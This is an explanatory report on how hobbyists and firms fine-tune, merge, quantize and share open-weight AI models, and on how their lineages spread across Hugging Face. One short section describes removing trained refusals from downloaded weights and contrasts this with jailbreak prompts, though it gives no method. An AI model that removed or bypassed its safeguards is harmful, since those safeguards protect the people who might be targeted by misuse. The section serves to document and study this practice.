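# Community Tools for Modifying Open AI Models and the Spread of Modified Versions

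## What is a modified open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. A modified version, or derivative, keeps most of the original model's abilities but differs where its maker wanted it to. Volunteers, small firms and university groups make derivatives to get, for example, better answers in an under-served language, better answers to medical questions, or pictures in a particular style. Many then put the result on a public website, where other people download it and change it again.

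Those parameters are mostly weights. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies the lists by large grids of numbers (matrices), layer after layer, and produces a probability for each word fragment, or token, that might come next. The numbers in the grids are the weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions are good. *Beyond the binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different aspects of its input. The same weights encode a model's French, its arithmetic and its tendency to decline certain requests.

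A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch how people use the model, close an account, or replace the model overnight. An open-weight release gives all of that up. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the same think tank, stress that nobody can recall such a model once it is out. (The common label "open-source" is looser, since a developer may publish the weights and keep the training data and code private.)

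According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) in 2025 were open-weight. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a British government institute's estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

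### Hubs, repositories and model cards

People share weights on hubs, which are public platforms that host models. Hugging Face is the largest. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models there. Civitai is a smaller hub, best known for image models.

Each entry on a hub is a repository, which is in effect a folder with the weight files, some small configuration files and usually a description. Repositories and models do not match one to one, because several repositories may hold copies of the same model and a single repository may hold several versions of one model.

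Each repository on Hugging Face also has metadata, a machine-readable record that lists the uploader's name, the model's name, the creation date, the number of downloads, the task, the licence and a set of tags. Some tags name the parent model and the kind of modification made to it. Researchers use these tags to trace a model's lineage, but this works only when the tags are present and correct.

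The model card is a longer description, written for people to read, that may cover intended uses, performance and risks. Laufer and colleagues found cards on 67% of the models. The median card was about 238 words long, and the shortest was 11 characters. For roughly a third of the models on the largest hub, a downloader has little information beyond the files and metadata.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on new data. The maker collects examples of the desired behaviour, such as medical questions with good answers or conversations in Swahili, and trains the base model on them, adjusting its weights so that it produces text more like the examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

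Full fine-tuning is expensive because of the memory it needs. For each weight, the training software also stores a gradient, which records the direction in which to move that weight, and usually two running averages of past gradients. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, notes that these extra numbers often take four bytes each, while the weight itself takes two. At those sizes, training a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 112 GB of fast memory, before counting the training text, compared with 16 GB to hold the weights for use. The company's rule of thumb is that full fine-tuning takes about ten times as many AI chips as running the same model, which means owning or renting data-centre hardware. *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), from MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi,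 calls full fine-tuning impractical in many cases for models with tens of billions of parameters.

Further training also takes some skill, because it can damage abilities the base model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The maker has to test those abilities as well as the new task.

The result is a complete new set of weights, as large as the original. Anyone who downloads it can run it without also downloading the base model.

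### LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to add on top of them. For a weight matrix W the modified matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Suppose W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns. B then has 4096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4096 columns, where the rank r is small. The product BA is also 4096 by 4096, so one can add it to W entry by entry. The constant α scales this correction. Training starts with B at zero, so BA is zero and the modified model starts out identical to the base.

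W holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers. A and B together hold r × (4096 + 4096), following the general formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), or 131,072 at rank 16. The maker therefore trains about 0.8% as many numbers, but the correction is limited to grids that can be built from 16 columns and 16 rows. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a change of this simple kind.

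On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank 4 and corrections on only some of the matrices, it also shrank the file saved for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 GB, including the base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

An adapter is just as portable for a model of the size that hobbyists use. Thinking Machines Lab counted 0.70 billion adapter parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, at the high rank of 256. The count is proportional to the rank, so a rank-16 adapter would have about 44 million parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up about 90 MB, compared with 16 GB for the base model.

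LoRA saves less computation than memory. For a matrix of width N, full fine-tuning does about 3N² multiplications for each token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error signal back to the previous layer, and N² to work out how each weight should change. LoRA replaces the last N² with 6Nr, so with N at 4096 and r at 16 it does 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. Its main benefit is therefore the memory it saves, which determines whether a job fits on the user's machine. Thinking Machines Lab reports that LoRA training needs hardware only slightly larger than running the model does. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's results with free software, presents the method as straightforward to set up and suited to small budgets.

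Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the adapter covered all the layers, but fell behind on datasets too large for the adapter's capacity. Even when the two methods score equally, they are not interchangeable. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) examined the weight matrices and found that the two methods leave very different structures in them.

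An adapter file works only when loaded with the base model it was made for, and a user can swap one adapter for another in moments. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing stock of ready-made adapters on Civitai and Hugging Face. A typical image adapter might teach a general image model one illustrator's style or one recurring character. An adapter's maker can also permanently add BA to W and upload the full-sized result, which runs on its own like any fine-tuned model.

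### Merges

A merge combines models that already exist, with no further training. Suppose two people have fine-tuned the same base model, one for medicine and one for Japanese. Write θ₀ for all the weights of the base, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of the two derivatives. Subtracting the base from a derivative leaves the change that its fine-tuning made. The person merging adds these changes back to the base, each multiplied by a chosen factor λ:

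θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) states the rule in this form. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in the medical model and 0.48 in the Japanese one, the changes are +0.06 and −0.02. Multiplying both changes by a factor of 1 and adding them to the base weight gives a merged weight of 0.54. Using a factor of one half for both gives 0.52, the average of the two derivatives. Software repeats this calculation for every weight in the model.

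It is a little surprising that this works, since nobody trained the two sets of changes to fit together. The main early evidence comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), who called the changes "task vectors" in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and added them together for eight image-recognition tasks. Merging two specialists kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate models, while merging all eight kept 91.2%. The researchers also found 427 compatible models that strangers had uploaded to Hugging Face, and added the most helpful of these changes to their own models for four text tasks. The average score rose only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6, but this required no access to the data behind the uploaded models.

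The parent models must have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and matrices, and for the simple methods they should derive from the same base model. One looser method, called "frankenmerging", stacks layers from several models into one larger model.

Merging models doesn't require powerful hardware. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes a free tool that loads only the parts of each model it needs at a given moment, so it runs even on a laptop with little memory and no graphics processor. Users write a short text recipe listing the parent models and the merging method, without any programming. A web version uploads the merged model straight to the user's Hugging Face repository. *LLMTailor* (2026) notes that the tool reads weight files but ignores the additional data needed to resume a training run. This isn't an obstacle for someone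 who only wants to combine published models, since hubs supply the weight files.

In their own test, Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with a general chat model. Both descend from Meta's Llama 2. The merged model that did best on the medical tests answered 39.2% of questions from the American medical licensing exam correctly, against 38.4% for the medical parent and 35.9% for the chat parent. On a broad test of knowledge it scored 48.0, compared with 33.1 for Meditron and 46.4 for the chat model. Merging therefore restored the general knowledge that the medical parent lacked without reducing medical performance, although a lead of under one point on the exam is too small to count as an improvement. The choice of method mattered, since one of the four methods scored 36.4% on the exam, below the medical parent. Other groups have used merging to build models for languages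 with little training text.

A merge, like a full fine-tune, is a complete set of weights that runs without its parents.

### Quantization

Quantization leaves the model's training alone and stores its weights less precisely. A model with N parameters at b bits each takes up

N × b/8 bytes

since a byte has eight bits. At the usual 16 bits, 8 billion parameters take 16 GB. At 4 bits they take about 4 GB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

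Four bits can express only 16 values, so the software has to round the weights. In one common scheme, it divides the weights into blocks of 32, stores one scale for each block, and replaces every weight with a whole number from −8 to 7. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.034 is stored as 3 and becomes 0.03 when the model runs. Each additional bit roughly halves the typical rounding error.

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, measured what the rounding does to Llama-3.1-8B. He converted the model with llama.cpp, a community-built program for running models on everyday computers, and gave each version the same five tests. These rows are a selection from the 13 formats he tried:

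| Bits per weight | Size by the formula | Measured size | Average of five tests | School mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 16 GB | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 77.6 |
| 8 | 8 GB | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 5 GB | 5.6 GB | 69.9 | 79.1 |
| 4 | 4 GB | 4.7 GB | 69.2 | 77.3 |
| 3 (smallest format) | 3 GB | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 68.3 |

The measured files are larger than the formula predicts because they also store the scales and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Losses are small down to 4 bits, and Kurt considers the apparent gain at 5 bits to be probably noise. At 3 bits the losses are noticeable and are largest in multi-step arithmetic, though two other 3-bit formats lost much less. These results cover only one model, and none of the five tests measures whether a quantized copy still refuses what the original refused.

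Conversion took between 27 and 43 seconds per file on a 96-core server. It would take longer on a home computer, but it needs only a single command and no training data. The result is again a complete model, in a smaller file that more people can run. The person who converts a model need not have helped make it, and may well start from someone else's fine-tune or merge.

### Altered weights and prompt tricks

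People can also remove trained refusals from weights they have downloaded. This differs from a jailbreak, in which a user words a prompt to trick an intact model into answering. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories whose labels suggested weakened safeguards, distinguishes the two by permanence. A jailbreak does not change the weights, so the model still refuses the next person who makes the same request plainly, and a company that hosts the model may block the trick once it learns of it. Removing the safeguards changes the model file itself, so every copy has the change and users need no special wording.

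Providers can block jailbreak prompts only on models they host. An unmodified open-weight model on a private computer receives no fixes unless its owner installs them, so a prompt that works on it today will otherwise still work next year. A jailbreak may also exist only in a private conversation, whereas a shared model with its safeguards removed is listed on a hub, usually with a name, an upload date and a download count.

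## How do community tools and forums turn one release into many versions?

Within days of a developer publishing a model's weights, other people upload quantized copies that fit on a laptop, copies with corrected settings, and fine-tunes trained on new data. Others upload merges, which combine several models. Volunteers and small firms add support for the new model to free programs that run the quantized copies on home computers. Users complain in public about problems with the copies, and some complaints lead to fixes in the programs. Rankings and download counts influence which fine-tunes and merges people notice.

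One release becomes many versions, rather than one version that keeps improving, because people can't easily edit weights together. A programmer who finds a mistake in shared software can propose a change to a few readable lines, but nobody can read a weight matrix that way, and retraining costs money. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, found that outsiders who propose changes to a model on Hugging Face mostly correct its documentation, and that developers rarely update the weights after release. Someone who wants a different model usually makes one and uploads it under a new name.

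### One release, step by step

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters, on 5 August 2025, two days before the closed model GPT-5. They were the company's first open language models in half a decade, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

To run such a model at home, a program needs code for the model's arrangement of layers. It also needs the right chat template, a short script that puts instructions, messages and earlier answers in the format of the model's training data. The format for gpt-oss, called Harmony, was new and kept the model's reasoning separate from its final answer. With a faulty template, the model often still runs, but its answers are worse or the program can't separate the parts of its output.

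Some of the support was ready on the first day. OpenAI's launch announcement listed llama.cpp, the community program for running models on everyday computers, among the projects it had worked with beforehand. Unsloth, a small company that makes fine-tuning software, uploaded copies in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp reads. On its *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* page, Unsloth thanks llama.cpp's developers and says it could not have released the files without them. On 9 August, *gpt-oss is here!* (2025) announced full support in node-llama-cpp, a library that lets JavaScript programs use llama.cpp. It said users needn't bother quantizing the models further, since OpenAI had already trained them in a format of about 4 bits per weight. Converting gpt-oss therefore mostly meant changing the file type, whereas a typical release arrives at 16 bits per weight and needs shrinking first.

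Fine-tuning came the same month, when the release notes in Unsloth's *gpt-oss is here! ✨* (2025) listed the first support for training the models. In a newsletter, Unsloth claimed that its software could fine-tune the smaller model in 14 GB of graphics memory, while every other method needed at least 65 GB. A good gaming card can provide 14 GB, but 65 GB requires data-centre hardware. These figures come from the company's own advertising, but even a much smaller saving would have let more people make derivatives.

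Meanwhile, on GitHub, where llama.cpp's developers keep their code, users reported in the thread *guide : running gpt-oss with llama.cpp* that tool calling failed. (In a tool call, the model's output contains a structured request, such as one to open a file, which another program carries out.) One user ran OpenAI's published test script for such software, and llama.cpp failed. *Weekly Project News*, a digest of GitHub activity, describes how users dealt with a related crash. Several people confirmed it on different machines and traced it to the function that reads the model's output, which left part of the text unread. They shared a patch that made the function read to the end, which stopped the crashes, and a formal proposal to change the program followed.

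By 17 August the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had posted notes on using the desktop program LM Studio to run an evaluation suite against gpt-oss on a Mac. A second Unsloth release that month, *August 2025 v2*, included another gpt-oss fix and support for training on longer texts.

Unsloth and llama.cpp's maintainers both published fixes to the gpt-oss chat template. A volunteer then started from Unsloth's version, added fixes from both, and included further protection against crashes when a message has empty fields. The volunteer uploaded the result to Hugging Face as *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*. Someone who downloads gpt-oss today can therefore choose between templates as well as weights.

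Community tools and forums also left gaps. In *Guidance Needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked whether anyone had fine-tuned gpt-oss, converted it to GGUF and run it in another local program without damaging the Harmony format. One person replied that they were working on the same thing and had bookmarked the question.

### How the tools developed

In early 2022 hobbyists had almost none of these tools. That August the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a good image model that could run on a gaming graphics card. Within weeks hobbyists had written graphical interfaces for it, and soon they were fine-tuning it and sharing the results, many of them on Civitai.

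Language models followed after a leak. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. On 10 March, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop by storing their weights at 4 bits. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected an archive of Reddit's r/LocalLLaMA forum that also begins on 10 March.

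New versions became cheap to make almost as quickly. That March, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to follow instructions for less than $600, and a volunteer used LoRA to reproduce the result within hours on a single gaming card. In May 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues published QLoRA, which keeps the base model at 4 bits per weight while training a LoRA adapter. They used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one professional graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

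In the early days of llama.cpp, an update to the program could make every existing model file unreadable. Lee and colleagues found frequent complaints about this on r/LocalLLaMA, where members supported GGUF, the replacement format introduced in August 2023. A GGUF file holds the weights together with the vocabulary and settings needed to run them, and developers can add new fields without breaking old files. One experienced member responded to the instability by starting KoboldCpp, a separate branch of llama.cpp meant to be more stable. Ollama, which appeared in mid-2023, removed most of the remaining installation work by letting users download and start a model with a single typed command.

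By 2024 merging existing models was the cheapest way to make a new one, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard gave people a reason to do it. The leaderboard, opened in 2023, automatically tested models that anyone could submit. Merged models crowded its upper ranks in early 2024, helped by MergeKit, a tool that can combine models on a laptop. If a parent model has seen the test questions in training, a merge can inherit that advantage along with the parent's abilities, and the leaderboard rewarded both. Hugging Face switched to harder tests in June 2024. That year NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also held a formal merging competition.

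Forum users were already wary of such scores. Lee and colleagues describe members who accused uploaders of picking favourable tests or reported that a highly ranked model had failed on their own tasks. They also cite Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that he more or less trusted only two evaluations of language models, one of them the r/LocalLLaMA comments section.

Much of the remaining selection happens through downloads and likes, because users can sort the hub by either. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of 2.67 million Hugging Face repositories, collected on 28 February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were about six months old or more and at least 300 MiB, only 66,909 (7%) had two or more likes. Among those 66,909, the popular models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to code and papers. The researchers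 measured 31 such features, dropped the redundant ones and trained a classifier on the rest. It separated popular from unpopular models fairly well. Given one model from each group, it would rank the more downloaded one higher about 86% of the time. This doesn't show that a longer card increases downloads, since the makers of a successful model also have more reason to document it. Downloads and likes agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.36), so a version that many programs fetch automatically may have few likes.

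### What each forum contributes

Complaints can lead to fixes most directly on GitHub, because the discussion sits beside the code. In the gpt-oss crash, a typical case, users reported the problem, diagnosed it and supplied the patch in one place.

Hugging Face gives each model a discussion page, where users can ask questions such as why a particular file won't load. Choksi and colleagues gathered data on 1,122,334 models uploaded between May 2022 and December 2024 and found comments or proposed changes on 8.5% of them. That activity lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. The models with the largest followings usually had the steepest declines in activity, the opposite of the pattern in successful open-source software. People stayed on the hub, though. In groups built around a shared interest, such as running models on Apple computers or role-playing, a burst of comments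 on one release died away and another began on the next.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, looked at what the comments say. They took 38 models with at least 50 discussion threads each, drew a random sample of 662 threads, half about general language models and half about multimodal models (which also handle images or sound), and had two people label the topics. A thread could have several labels. This is a selection from the 781 labels they assigned:

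| Topic | General models | Multimodal models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and licensing | 113 | 24 | 137 |
| Running and deploying the model | 46 | 75 | 121 |
| Documentation and tutorials | 29 | 43 | 72 |
| Performance on core tasks | 20 | 52 | 72 |
| Training and fine-tuning | 31 | 36 | 67 |
| Memory and computing power | 26 | 21 | 47 |
| Bias and content moderation | 3 | 1 | 4 |

About half of all labels concerned obtaining, running or adapting a model, and hardly any concerned moderation. Almost all of the 38 models were official releases from companies or research groups, so the figures are weak evidence of what people discuss under derivatives. Users who object to a model's refusals may simply find another version.

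The number for access is large mainly because of Meta's Llama models, which require users to accept a licence and wait for approval. Choksi and colleagues read the threads on Meta's discussion page for one of them, Llama 3 8B. A thread about rejected requests drew 53 responses, and in several discussions users directed each other to unofficial copies of the weights that others had re-uploaded. Meta's restriction thus created demand for these copies.

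People use Reddit, particularly r/LocalLLaMA, to compare models and decide what to work on next. Lee and colleagues started with 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, chose 23 of those topics, and read the posts with the most comments. They report this sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place, and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. One researcher coded the whole sample and discussed the coding with the others.

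Researchers found a recurring sequence in community forums. Someone shares something useful but incomplete, other members point out what is missing, and somebody supplies it. Their clearest example is WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned language model. Its maker published the model and the training method but couldn't afford to train other sizes. Commenters asked for them, several members donated computing power, and the group produced versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, which they then shared in various quantized formats. Three sizes at, say, four levels of quantization would make twelve files from one person's experiment. In another thread, a member tested how much quality a model lost at different levels of quantization, and others added their own results for 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits.

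Discord, a chat service organised into private or semi-private servers, is best for quick help and for coordinating a project. Choksi and colleagues note that most of the activity around EleutherAI, a volunteer-founded research group that has trained several open models, takes place on Discord, and that its members use Hugging Face mainly to store weights. Discord conversations are the hardest to study because search engines don't index them and owners can close their servers. Most research on open-model communities therefore covers Reddit and Hugging Face.

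### Why people do the work

Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA often prefer open models because they want control. One member's work had broken when a company changed its hosted model without notice. Another used language models in therapy and had to keep patients' data on a local machine. Some objected to enriching "some American company" with their data, though members generally did not mind Meta's commercial reasons for releasing Llama as long as the releases continued. Many disliked the filters on commercial systems, which one compared to a dull knife, and wanted models for horror stories or erotic role-play.

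Saving money is a weaker reason to run models at home once the price of the computer is included. One member worked out that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest provider, but this left out the hardware. Another calculated that an Apple machine would have to run at its limit for six years to pay for itself at OpenAI's prices. Owning the hardware does make each further experiment nearly free, and several members said this drew them into tinkering.

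These are mostly reasons to use open models. Making and sharing a derivative takes extra effort, and there is less evidence about why people do it. Praise motivates some of them. The developers of a phone app and of a voice assistant both published their source code after enthusiastic responses on the forum. Some members earn money by selling fine-tuned models or installing systems for businesses. The company Unsloth also benefits from its free uploads, since in its guide to gpt-oss it tells readers to use its files and train with its software.

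For some people, reputation matters more than money. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven people who developed, moderated or used a free program for making deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. Hobbyists said they labelled their fakes as fakes to get credit for their skill, and professionals posted theirs to attract clients. The project accepted donations, but no interviewee gave them as a reason for taking part. Neither study counted how many contributors held each motive, so the motives can't be reliably ranked.

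### Who is responsible for misuse?

Widder and colleagues also asked the deepfake project's members what they thought they owed to people whose faces might appear in its output. The members had a public policy against non-consensual and deceptive uses, but they believed they had almost no means of enforcing it and gave three main reasons.

The face-swapping project's licence made legally binding what the free-software movement calls Freedom 0, the principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. The project's leaders felt that they could not go back on the licence without rewriting everything. Members also argued that stopping work would change nothing, because the original face-swapping code had been circulating since an anonymous user posted it on Reddit. They said that the program was only a tool, like paint or Photoshop, and that blame belonged to the user.

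The leaders had considered building in a filter against pornography but decided not to. They argued that anyone could delete it from the code, and that the people who wanted it gone would gather around an altered copy with no ethical rules or moderators. This is a serious argument, and it also applies to open-weight models. One interviewee countered that most people who want to make such pornography don't care how the program works, so a filter would stop many of them even though a good programmer could remove it. His point loses force when users don't have to remove the filter themselves because one skilled person has uploaded an altered version, as later happened with the safeguards of language models.

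The leaders instead refused to help people make pornographic deepfakes, and banned those who asked how on their Discord server or message board. Because the software was hard to use well, losing this help was a real setback, although users could avoid a ban by not mentioning their purpose. One leader also sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports but took no action, because the reports helped him improve the program.

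The rules were partly a response to outside pressure. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put its page behind a login. One leader said that the project's public policy was a response to those measures, and that GitHub had required a code of conduct before it would lift the login. Platforms can evidently push a volunteer project towards stricter norms, at least when its members want people to find it. However, the researchers had chosen this project because it already took a public position on ethics. A competing project linked directly to a pornographic site and, its rivals complained, had faced no such restrictions.

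Lee and colleagues found the same belief in inevitability on r/LocalLLaMA, but less concern about harm. Members in their sample rated the risk from free fine-tuning as low and argued that bad actors would exist whether or not models were available. Some welcomed the release of weights because it would make later legislation hard to enforce. They also objected to removing models from trusted hubs because people would download them through less secure channels instead, where malicious files would be more likely.

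Individual makers tend to pass responsibility on to the user. Choksi and colleagues quote the model card of a popular merged model for anime images. Its maker acknowledged that many of the models combined in it descended from a leaked model, advised caution, and left users responsible for any explicit pictures.

### Do forums make iteration faster?

Some fixes, versions and tools clearly came out of community discussions. The patch for the gpt-oss crash came out of the discussion of the crash. The extra sizes of WizardVicunaLM came from people who had read the thread and offered their machines. Lee and colleagues trace a toolkit for testing document-search systems to a conversation in which members complained that nobody was testing such systems.

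It is much less clear that forums speed up the production of versions in general. Lee and colleagues read the most-commented posts, where a response was most likely, and had no comparison group of projects that received none. Their sample would therefore include few requests that everyone ignored. New models also don't seem to need much discussion. Between the first and last three months of Choksi and colleagues' data, the number of new models grew about fifteenfold and the number of comments about ninefold, and over 90% of all models had no comments. The bursts of comments they charted came when a model was released, which suggests that releases produce discussion at least as much as the reverse. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had arranged some of the fastest support before any user could complain.

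Comments on Hugging Face understate the role of forums, since a model with an empty discussion page may have come out of a long argument on Discord. But cheap tools and a steady supply of new base models could account for most of the growth in modified versions. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) describes much of the activity on Hugging Face as individuals fine-tuning models that large companies have released, and a person can do that without talking to anyone.

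A better test would compare similar releases that received more and less forum attention, and check whether each complaint came before the fix and how long the fix took. *Economies of Open Intelligence* provides some of the data needed, with weekly download histories for 851,000 Hugging Face models from June 2020 to August 2025, and Reddit and GitHub posts are dated. Until someone combines these sources, the safest reading is that forum users are good at finding faults and sometimes determine which sizes and formats exist, but their effect on the overall pace is unknown.

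## What do the family trees of shared models show?

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent of a new model, and researchers have used this information to draw family trees of the models on the hub. The trees show that a few base models account for most derivatives, and that most new language-model derivatives are now built on Chinese base models. They also show that labels and documentation change from parent to child in ways that make a model harder to trace. The trees leave out most of the hub because only about a quarter of repositories name a parent.

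### From tags to trees

Laufer and colleagues drew family trees for the 1.86 million models in their 2025 count. They downloaded every model's metadata, then fetched the model cards one at a time. A tag that begins "base_model:finetune:" ends with the parent's name, so it links a model to its parent. A program can follow these links upwards from any derivative until it reaches a model that declares no parent.

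One of their examples is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its tree had five generations and contained IBM's original and 146 derivatives, many of them by outside developers. The original had eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Sixteen had no children. The other two, both fine-tunes, accounted for the remaining 128 descendants, and one had far more than the other.

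Most trees on the hub are wide and shallow. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected 2,556,240 model records on 3 February 2026 and found a valid parent link for 750,495 of them. After removing faulty links, they had a network of 685,139 models, including about 61,000 base models. Only 29,286 models had both a parent and a derivative, so roughly 95% of derivatives had no recorded derivatives of their own. A few lines are much longer, and Laufer and colleagues found some nearly 40 generations deep. Models with several parents, such as merges, join separate trees. The largest connected group held 43.7% of the network.

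Wei and colleagues then asked whether a derivative takes over from its parent as the model people build on. For each derivative they looked at the next 90 days and counted the new models that descended from it alone (X), from its parent alone (Z), or from both (Y). The score is

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

The score is 1/6, slightly in the derivative's favour, if three new models come from the derivative, two from the parent and one from both. The actual average was −0.53, and the most common value was close to −1, which means people kept building on the parent. This result is partly due to how the score is calculated. If a fine-tune of a very popular base attracts 20 derivatives while the base attracts 2,000, the fine-tune scores −0.98, although 20 derivatives is far more than most models get.

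The same concentration appears when models gain a new ability. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses data published by Laufer and colleagues to study vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text models, only 50 (0.2%) produced vision-language models. Of the vision-language models made by fine-tuning, 94.5% had a parent that could already handle images. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the kind of input a model takes, because adding images requires attaching and training a new component. Three parents accounted for 48.9% of the fine-tuning links between vision-language models. Donut, a document-reading model from the Korean company Naver, had the largest share, at 28.2%. Cebrian calls this pattern a "founder effect", a biological term for a few early arrivals shaping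 a whole population.

About 60% of the vision-language models had no recorded parent. Cebrian treats them as new roots but warns that missing declarations may inflate the number. Many such models reuse an existing text model as a component, and the second most prolific founder has Mistral 7B, a French text model, in its name. Cebrian also gives a total of 3.02 million lineage links across the hub, more than four times the number Wei and colleagues extracted from a larger hub about half a year later. The two studies must have counted links differently, so the percentages are safer to use than the totals.

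### Why do siblings resemble each other?

Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as a rough equivalent of DNA and measured how much of it relatives share. They turned the metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term, by multiplying how often the term appears by how rare it is across the hub. The similarity of two models with lists v₁ and v₂ is the cosine of the angle between them:

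similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

If a Swahili tag is five times as rare as an Apache 2.0 licence tag, a model with both tags has a similarity score of 0.98 with a model that has only the Swahili tag, and 0.20 with one that has only the Apache tag. The researchers compared only fine-tunes, because merges have several parents and other kinds of derivative rarely have descendants. They repeated the comparison with two other measures and with the text of the model cards, and the general pattern held.

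Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, as expected. Surprisingly, two fine-tunes of the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect. Suppose a trait has two possible values, and each child changes it with probability m, independently of its siblings. Parent and child agree with probability 1 − m. Two siblings agree if both keep the trait or both change it, which has probability (1 − m)² + m². When m is 0.15, parent and child agree 85% of the time and siblings 74.5%. Siblings agree more often than parent and child only when m is above one half, so that most children depart from the parent in the same way. Laufer and colleagues infer that traits change quickly and in consistent directions, and they suggest that market demand and developers' habits guide these changes.

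That inference is plausible, but the metadata may exaggerate the effect. Licences changed in only 15% of the links they studied and tasks in 23%, both well below one half, so these traits could produce the pattern only if nearly all the children of certain parents changed together. Another possible explanation is that every fine-tune of a given model carries a tag with that model's name, while the parent itself does not. The measure gives the name a lot of weight because it is a rare term, and the researchers describe no step that removes it before the comparison. Training software also writes the same standard tags and sentences for everyone who uses it.

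The result is good evidence that people label fine-tunes of the same parent similarly, but much weaker evidence that the models behave similarly, since nobody compared their weights or answers. Similar text may help someone tracing an unlabelled model find the right family, but it won't distinguish the model's parent from a sibling.

### Three drifts

The clearest trend is in licences, which tend to change from restrictive and company-written ones to ones that allow almost anything or ask only that derivatives stay open. Laufer and colleagues could compare the licences of parent and child models in 320,065 links, and in about 48,000 of these the child's licence was different. For each pair among the 20 most common licences, they checked which direction of change was more frequent. A single ordering, from restrictive to open, fitted 132 of the 140 directions.

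Google's licence for its Gemma models comes first in that ordering. It requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it restricts sexually explicit uses. When a Gemma derivative changes licence, it most often moves to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have neither condition. Some derivatives also drop their parent model's ban on commercial use. Laufer and colleagues conclude that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. But these changes could also result from carelessness, if uploaders simply pick a familiar licence from a menu.

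Changing the licence label on a modified model generally doesn't cancel the original developer's terms, and the next person to build on the model may break them without knowing. It also makes the model's origin harder to trace. A model labelled with the Llama 3 licence probably descends from Llama 3, while one labelled Apache 2.0 could descend from almost any model.

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, which tracks downloads rather than family trees, found that among the most popular models, those with open-use licences had a slightly smaller share of downloads in 2025 than before. Among these models, those with no documented licence made up 17% of downloads up to 2022 and 31% in 2025. This is compatible with derivatives being more permissive than their parents, because developers may be releasing base models on stricter terms, or users may be turning to models with no stated licence.

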